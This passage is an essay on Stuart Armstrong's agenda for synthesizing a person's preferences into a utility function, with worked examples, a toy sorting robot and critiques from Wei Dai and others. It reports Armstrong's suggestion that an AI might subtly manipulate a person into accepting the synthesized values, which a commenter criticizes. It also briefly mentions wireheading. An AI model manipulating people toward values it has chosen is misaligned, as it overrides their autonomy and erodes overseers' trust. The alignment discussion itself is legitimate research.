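Before adding preferences, the AI has to put them on a common scale, because doubling every number in a utility function doesn't change the choices it leads to. In the interview, Armstrong favored scoring the best possible outcome as 1 and the average outcome as 0, but he admitted he hadn't found a method with all the formal properties he wanted. The average depends on which outcomes the AI includes, so including different ones affects how much each preference counts. The AI then multiplies each scaled preference by its weight and adds the results.

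Armstrong's 2018 example is someone who loves bacon and wants to stay slim. He didn't work it out with particular curves, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Let x be the share of occasions on which the person indulges. Bacon gives a reward of √x and slimness a reward of √(1 − x), so each further serving adds less than the one before. If bacon has weight 3 and slimness has weight 2, the AI should maximize

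3√x + 2√(1 − x).

At the best x, the gain from slightly more bacon equals the loss from being slightly less slim, so 3/√x = 2/√(1 − x). Squaring both sides gives 9(1 − x) = 4x, so x = 9/13, which means the person indulges about 69% of the time.

Now suppose the rewards are x and 1 − x. The total is 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x, which is highest at x = 1. The person eats bacon at every opportunity, and the slimness reward is zero even though it has two-fifths of the weight. Armstrong wrote in the agenda that compromises would appear naturally from the weighted sum, but in this example they appear only when the rewards have diminishing returns. He expects most human values to have diminishing returns. That is plausible for bacon, but less obvious for happy lives, since someone may think that the billionth matters as much as the first.

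The weights given to preferences may need correcting. For example, people often want to be slim because they expect to be healthier or happier. The AI could consider how a person would feel about becoming slim without those benefits. If the person would no longer care, the weight given to being slim belongs to health or happiness instead.

The 2018 version also averaged the weights a person would have in futures where the AI did not interfere with their values. If the AI foresaw that the person would find dieting miserable and give up, it would lower the weight of slimness now. This is strange in a plan by someone so worried about value drift, because it can treat a predictable failure of willpower as a change of mind. The 2019 agenda avoids this by synthesizing the person's preferences at a single time.

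### Preferences about preferences

Many people think they should favor their long-term goals over their short-term urges, but the default method doesn't particularly do so. Suppose the bacon lover has such a meta-preference, and it lowers the weight of bacon from 3 to 2. With the square-root rewards, the best x falls from 0.69 to 0.5. With the linear rewards, every x becomes equally good, and any further cut, however small, would take the person from constant bacon to none.

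A meta-preference can reduce the weight given to another preference to zero, but not below it. Someone who says "I'm not worried about my weight" is giving up the wish to be slim, and the AI shouldn't conclude that they want to be fat. Higher-level preferences don't automatically override lower-level ones. A vague desire to follow some formal standard of behavior needn't overrule a strong love for a particular person.

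Meta-preferences can also refer to themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is a simple preference, so it could keep increasing its own weight, while "I want complex values" is just as simple and could undermine itself. To prevent this, Armstrong puts meta-preferences in an order in the agenda and lets each one affect only those below it. In 2018, he instead barred values from endorsing themselves directly and averaged the results over every possible order. Some self-referring preferences still don't fit, and he leaves them unsolved.

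People may want to change the method as well as the weights. A philosopher, for example, can ask for simple preferences to count for more, but cannot require the final utility function to be simple. The AI first combines the highest-level preferences about method in the default way, then uses the result to decide how to combine the next level down. Armstrong keeps a default at every stage so that the process always reaches an answer.

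The critic who compared the plan with image recognition distrusted this part. People often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them, and the critic trusted an AI less with every added layer of such reasoning. Armstrong's ordering prevents endless loops, but foolish meta-preferences can still do a lot of damage if the person holds them strongly.

### Values that people don't want to trade away

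Armstrong cares about reducing both poverty and the risk of human extinction, but he wouldn't mind working on only one of them if that were the best use of his effort. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, and he would complain if he had to give up either one for good. He calls the first pair preferences about the world and the second pair identity preferences, which concern the sort of person he wants to be. Identity preferences seem more fragile to him, so by default he would combine them with a smooth minimum, which gives the most weight to the least satisfied preference.

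A common formula for the smooth minimum of two scores G and R is −ln(e^−G + e^−R). Suppose, again for illustration, that generosity scores 1 and reading scores 4. The formula gives about 0.95, close to the lower score. Raising generosity by one point adds about 0.92 to the total, while raising reading by one point adds only 0.03. An AI using this formula would focus on raising generosity until the two scores were closer.

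Unlike a weighted sum, the smooth minimum protects neglected values even when their rewards are linear. However, somebody has to decide which preferences belong to identity and where each scale starts. The starting point matters because adding 3 to every generosity score would remove the imbalance in this example. Armstrong says a person's own sense of how to trade off their preferences should ultimately determine how the AI combines them.

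### A robot that sorts eggs and cubes

Later in 2019 Armstrong tried the procedure on an imaginary robot in *Full toy model for preference learning*. The robot sorts "bleggs" (blue eggs) and "rubes" (red cubes) from a conveyor belt into bins. For a rube, it prefers the rube bin to the blegg bin with weight 20, the rube bin to the floor with weight 12, and the floor to the blegg bin with weight 12. These preferences agree on the order but not on the distances, since the two gaps of 12 add up to 24 instead of 20.

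Armstrong first planned to give each comparison its own small utility function and add them all up, but this can give the wrong ranking. Suppose someone prefers A to B and to C, and prefers B to C, D and E, all with equal weight. Each comparison adds half a point to the winner and subtracts half a point from the loser. B then ties with A at 1 point because it appears in more comparisons, even though the person prefers A to B.

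He replaced the addition with a least-squares rule. The AI looks for utilities whose gaps match the weights as closely as possible, squaring each mismatch and counting it more if the preference is strong. If the floor is worth 0, the rube bin v and the blegg bin −v, the AI minimizes

20(20 − 2v)² + 12(12 − v)² + 12(12 − v)².

The best v is about 10.46. The robot cares less about bleggs, so each of these weights is 3 lower for them, and the same rule gives 8.60 for putting a blegg in the right bin.

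The results for the conveyor belt are stranger. The robot dislikes seeing objects move toward the exit, but it has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg elsewhere. Because no preference connects the two groups, Armstrong sets the average utility of each to zero, which gives some positions on the belt positive utility. A common-sense assignment would start a blegg at 0 and lower its utility to −4 as it leaves the room.

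The robot's meta-preference that only preferences involving the bins should matter, which has weight 2, then removes the belt utilities. These run from +2 to −4.44, but the meta-preference acts on the weights of the underlying preferences, which are only 2 and 1, and reduces both to zero. Another meta-preference, with weight 1, is that the robot should treat rubes and bleggs symmetrically. It moves the main weights from 20 and 17 to 19 and 18, and would need a weight of at least 1.5 to make them equal.

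The robot could also want to change the method, for instance by penalizing preferences whose weight varies a lot with the wording of the question. How much this changes the result depends on the weight of the default method, which a designer has to choose because it doesn't come from the robot's preferences. If the subject were human, that weight would determine how easily the person could overrule the designer.

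The example shows that the arithmetic can produce an answer, but Armstrong invented the robot's preferences and assumed that machine learning would ignore the unimportant differences between questions. One reader pointed out that people answering surveys struggle to use a consistent scale for things that differ enormously in importance, and often don't notice. An AI that took their answers at face value would start with the wrong weights, and the least-squares rule would fit a utility function to those wrong weights.

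## Would the synthesis avoid the dangers Armstrong saw in a single ideal?

Errors in the weights would do less harm if many different mixtures turned out to be adequate, as Armstrong hopes. He expects the person's own preferences to steer the synthesis away from disaster. Suppose the AI combines someone's preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth, extends them badly, and arrives at a plan to kill everyone. The person's strong preference against killing everyone would pull the result away from that plan. Armstrong 7 lacked this protection because he had revised away his earlier objections before he made his plans.

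Armstrong also expects a vast future to have room for many values. An AI might eventually control the energy of billions of galaxies. With the diminishing returns he expects, a neglected value should eventually gain more from the next galaxy than a favorite one. For illustration, let each value grow with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, and let one have weight 99 and the other weight 1. If the second gets a share b, the AI maximizes

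99 ln(1 − b) + ln b.

The best split satisfies 99/(1 − b) = 1/b, so b = 0.01. One percent of a billion galaxies is ten million, which is plenty for a minor preference.

The result is different for values without diminishing returns. Suppose someone thinks each extra galaxy of happy people is worth as much as the last, and values the outcome at r + 100 ln s, where r galaxies go to happy people and s to everything else. Another galaxy adds 1 if it goes to happy people and about 100/s if it goes to everything else. The AI therefore gives 100 galaxies to everything else and the rest to happy people, whether it has a thousand galaxies or a billion. Armstrong doubts that many people value things this way. Hardly anyone feels that a trillion cubed people would be a trillion times better than a trillion squared, so people grow more willing to trade numbers for other things as the numbers rise. He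 is probably right about most people, and a hundred galaxies may be enough for everything else anyway.

Opposed preferences are harder to satisfy together, though Armstrong thinks few are exact opposites. An altruist with murderous tendencies, for example, could combine charity work with aggressive online games. But in the AXRP interview, Armstrong acknowledged that a wish for extreme suffering can't easily share the universe with a wish for human flourishing, although a wish for paperclips can.

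### Can the AI check its own values?

No real AI could carry out the full synthesis, which involves millions of judgments that the person never made. Armstrong thinks a rough version would still rule out most disasters. For example, an AI might consider ending all meaningful human contact because contact sometimes hurts and people dislike pain. We can see that most people would hate total loneliness, so a very intelligent AI should be able to infer this too.

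One commenter asked how the AI's intelligence could help. If engineers build a separate procedure for synthesizing preferences and give its output to the AI, a clever AI will pursue that output even if the procedure was bad. Armstrong replied that he meant only that if the ideal synthesis is a good definition of what a person wants, a smart AI can approximate it without making mistakes that people would easily spot. The commenter then asked why anyone should trust the definition. Armstrong said much of the agenda was devoted to justifying it, but that it needed more research.

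This reply defends only part of the argument. The Future of Life Institute describes the AI as doing most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the synthesis process. A smart AI could detect that a rough calculation had overlooked loneliness, because the definition covers loneliness. But if the designers gave too little weight to people's convictions about extreme situations, a smarter AI would just apply that weighting more accurately. It also couldn't find the error by comparing its answer with a known right one, since none exists. This is one reason Armstrong talks about constructing a utility function rather than learning one.

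People would therefore have to do some of the checking. Armstrong suggested running the synthesis in toy environments, writing down a few criteria that the result must meet, and perhaps having a final judge who can reject it. He also admitted that his greatest fear was that he would keep adding patches and stop only when he couldn't think of any more, which is the weakness he had criticized in other methods. In 2019 he estimated a chance of 10% or a little more that this route could lead to a safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful elsewhere.

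### What if one moral theory is true?

Wei Dai objected that the plan seemed to assume there are no moral facts beyond what people prefer. Moral realists think such facts exist. If they are right, the true theory could be total hedonic utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's pleasure and subtracts their pain. In that case, a mix of ordinary human preferences might devote only a small fraction of the universe to what the true theory values, which Dai thought would be a terrible outcome.

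How terrible it would be to get only a tenth of the resources depends on how value grows with resources. If twice the resources support twice as many happy lives, value is proportional to resources, and a tenth of the resources yields a tenth of the value. On a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best possible future scores 1, a future that almost everyone alive would welcome might then score 0.1, which is closer to extinction than to the best outcome. If value grew with the square root of resources instead, a tenth of the resources would yield about 32% of the value.

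Armstrong said he would defer to a specific theory if someone had compelling reasons to follow it. He thinks this is very unlikely because moral realism has seemed less coherent to him the more he has worked on the subject. His usual response to realists is "define your terms and start proving your claims". The one version he finds coherent bases morality on acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by predicting each other. Even that version would first need a synthesis of each agent's preferences. If strong evidence for some other theory appeared, designers could build that theory into the synthesis, or tell people about it and synthesize their changed preferences.

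Deferring to evidence works only if the evidence arrives before the AI commits to a synthesis, and telling people about a theory helps only if they believe it. Armstrong also says he wouldn't mind adding some realist assumptions, since he sees this as a small shift among adequate outcomes. A utilitarian might think most of the value in the universe depends on that shift. But an AI that followed only utilitarianism would sacrifice people's other values if the theory were false. Dai wanted to avoid any plan, including this one, that commits humanity to one view of what morality is.

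### Fixing values too early

Dai's alternative is to work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he warned that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably cause astronomical waste. He saw a small hope that someone would find a method that most philosophically sophisticated people could recognize as right, as most people now do with the methods of mathematics and science. Without one, he thought the world would need to coordinate so that competition didn't push anyone into locking in human values, which he doesn't think would be easy. In *The argument from philosophical difficulty*, Dai (2019) found drawbacks in every future he compared, including one where people learn a great deal of philosophy before developing more technology and one where they program a solution to metaphilosophy into an AI.

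Another commenter answered that people must eventually hand control to some framework or method of reflection specified in advance, though they may not know whether it is the right one. That is true of any plan, but it leaves open when to stop looking. Dai has since compared the problem with cryptography, where anyone may invent a cipher but nobody should rely on it for anything important until experts have reviewed it extensively and agree that it is probably secure. By that standard, Armstrong's synthesis isn't ready to use.

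The synthesis allows for philosophy if the person wants it. Someone may wish that their preferences were more like the ones CEV would produce, and the synthesis would take that wish into account. Dai said he would worry less about a synthesis of someone like the philosopher William MacAskill, who tries to work out his values by doing philosophy. But an AI that extracted MacAskill's meta-preferences correctly would apparently have to learn philosophy from him. Armstrong expected a less impressive result, which he considers adequate. MacAskill would see roughly why the AI had built it, but would find it partly ad hoc and less unified than he would like.

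Dai also thought many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong said that in that case he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. This is sensible, but the designer has to judge which meta-preferences are terrible, and the designer's philosophy may be no better than theirs.

Armstrong expects human values to stabilize soon anyway, but he thinks people could still grow after that by gaining skills and knowledge. For example, someone who wants whatever society makes humanity flourish could become an anarchist after learning that anarchism does. Changes in basic values are more difficult. Gradually making everyone less selfish, up to a preset level, seems like a cheat to him because we would already know the end point. Letting values drift within set limits would be more like real growth, but he thinks it would always reduce efficiency somewhat, so people would have to want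 it enough to accept that loss.

### Bigots and people who refuse

The synthesis corrects false beliefs but not bad values. Suppose one employer won't hire members of some group because he thinks they are incompetent, and another won't because he hates them. The AI would correct the first employer's mistake, which would remove his preference, but it would leave the second employer's hatred in place. Armstrong accepts that the synthesis would give a bigoted person a bigoted utility function, since he set out to describe a person's preferences rather than improve them.

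He would deal with some of this when combining different people's preferences, by first removing preferences for others to be worse off. He thinks there are strong reasons from game theory to do so, and that designers could also add human rights or other moral rules. He leaves all this outside the agenda. The simplest method would weight each person's utilities by their intensity and add them up. But he notes in *Combining individual preference utility functions* that many preferences concern what other people do or experience, such as wishes to promote a religion or a culture. Under this method, a few people who care intensely about how their neighbors worship could outweigh neighbors who care only mildly. Removing hostile preferences wouldn't solve this, because people promoting their religion may sincerely want to help.

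People may also refuse the result. Armstrong imagines an AI telling someone "this is what you really prefer" and the person answering "no!" almost regardless of what the AI says. Nearly everyone has at least a weak preference against having values imposed on them. Armstrong suggests that the AI could make a first version and refine it with the person. He also suggests that, if everyone were confident the utility function was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person toward accepting it.

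A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't let people change their minds, and warned that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust it less. The commenter seems right, because Armstrong worked hard to stop the AI from influencing the preferences it measures, and his suggestion would bring that influence back after the measurement. A refusal may also be the only sign that the synthesis has gone wrong.

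### Extending a concept to new cases

Dai also doubted that machine learning could extend the idea of positive conscious experience to arbitrary physical systems. He thinks people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, so an AI might have to learn to do philosophy too.

Even ordinary concepts can be extended to new situations in several ways. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Charlie Steiner gave the example of health. Today, wanting to be healthy and wanting one's organs to stay in a certain condition lead to much the same choices. With better technology, someone who wants to be healthy might happily become a cyborg, while someone who wants to preserve their organs would object. A commenter suggested that an AI could find the cases where the possible meanings lead to different choices and ask people about them. Steiner doubted that this would be enough,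 because people contradict themselves about unfamiliar situations.

Armstrong's later work at Aligned AI is about this problem. He calls it concept extrapolation, and in the AXRP interview he placed it at the center of AI alignment. The company's benchmark starts with pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". An AI could learn to sort them by the faces or by the words. It is then shown pictures in which the face and the word don't match. It should detect the mismatch and propose both readings of its goal instead of silently picking one.

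Counting only two features is a human judgment, since each curve of a mouth or a letter could also count as a feature. Armstrong found that unlabeled data can show which distinctions matter. If an AI has seen only a zero above a zero and a one above a one, hundreds of fragments of the digits predict the label equally well. Unlabeled pictures of a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can vary separately. He also described CoinRun, a simple video game in which agents trained with a coin at the far right learned to run right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else.

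Armstrong thinks getting the right reading onto the list is harder than choosing it. Once an AI has narrowed the options to videos of happy people and actual happy people, he considers most of the problem solved, since the AI could then be told the answer or compromise between the two. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked about stranger readings, such as one in which someone wants a high bank balance only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one afterward. No compromise satisfies both that reading and the normal one. Armstrong answered that odd readings tend to cancel, since for every one in which a value reverses there is another in which it doubles. Filan then asked why the normal reading wouldn't cancel with its opposite too, leaving the person indifferent to everything. Armstrong appealed to simplicity, to the fact that other human values don't reverse without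 a reason, and to people's meta-preferences against such reversals. These grounds are reasonable, but they are further assumptions about what people value that the designer has to supply.

The method only partly helps with Dai's problem. So far, having a living brain and behaving as if one has feelings have mostly occurred together, but software could separate them. An AI could list both as possible meanings of "positive experience", but more pictures or behavior wouldn't show which systems feel anything. If the AI split its resources between the two meanings, it would avoid the worst mistake but might use half the universe for minds that feel nothing.

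Armstrong doesn't claim that a good extension always exists. He counts the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a success, and thinks we will learn more from experiments than from theory about how often such extensions work. He gave 40% odds that a formula could identify wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal. One option he gives for choosing between readings is to idealize human feedback in ways that people themselves would accept. That could bring back some of the dangers of idealization, although it would apply to particular concepts rather than a person's whole character.

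### Is a utility function the right target?

Some critics doubt that an AI should have a utility function for a person at all. Rohin Shah, writing in the *Alignment Newsletter* in July 2019, thought the agenda's problems were worth studying. But he thought finding a utility function that an AI can safely optimize was neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, and he preferred approaches that looked more tractable.

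Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that utility functions assume people can always rank their options. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. They may be unable to say that either is better. But the two aren't equally good, since a small pay rise in one country wouldn't settle the matter. An AI using a utility function will favor one or treat them as exactly tied.

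Some theorists reply that a person with such gaps will accept trades that leave them worse off. They might trade the free country for the secure one, then the secure one for the free country with a lower salary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. This rule is a good answer to the worry about losing trades, but Armstrong was worried about people editing their own minds, and the rule doesn't show that they would leave the gaps in place.

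Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as health, beauty and honesty. In their account, a person first evaluates the options by each concept, then weighs the results against each other where possible, and then decides. Armstrong's partial preferences resemble the first stage, since each compares situations in one respect. But his AI always finishes the weighing, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let some options stay unranked.

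They also suggest a way around the proof that behavior alone can't reveal what someone wants. An AI could assume that people's mistakes come from using limited time and mental effort sensibly. This would rule out the interpretation that Kasparov wanted to lose at chess but was terrible at losing. In Armstrong's terms, this is another normative assumption, and a fairly plausible one.

They propose instead to align an AI with standards for its role. A good assistant would help the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which country is better. It would respect changes in the person's values, and might refuse to help them hurt someone. The people affected would negotiate the standards for each kind of AI. A single score would still be fine for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip.

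This approach deals more directly with bigotry and refusal than Armstrong's synthesis does. An assistant could turn down a bigot's request without first working out what the bigot really wants, and different people would need to agree only on what each kind of AI may do. But negotiations can fail, and the paper suggests sometimes using norms people would hypothetically agree on. Someone would then have to decide how to imagine that agreement, much as CEV's designers have to decide how to extrapolate a person. The assistant would also need to tell legitimate changes in a person's values from illegitimate ones, and the paper says it isn't obvious how.
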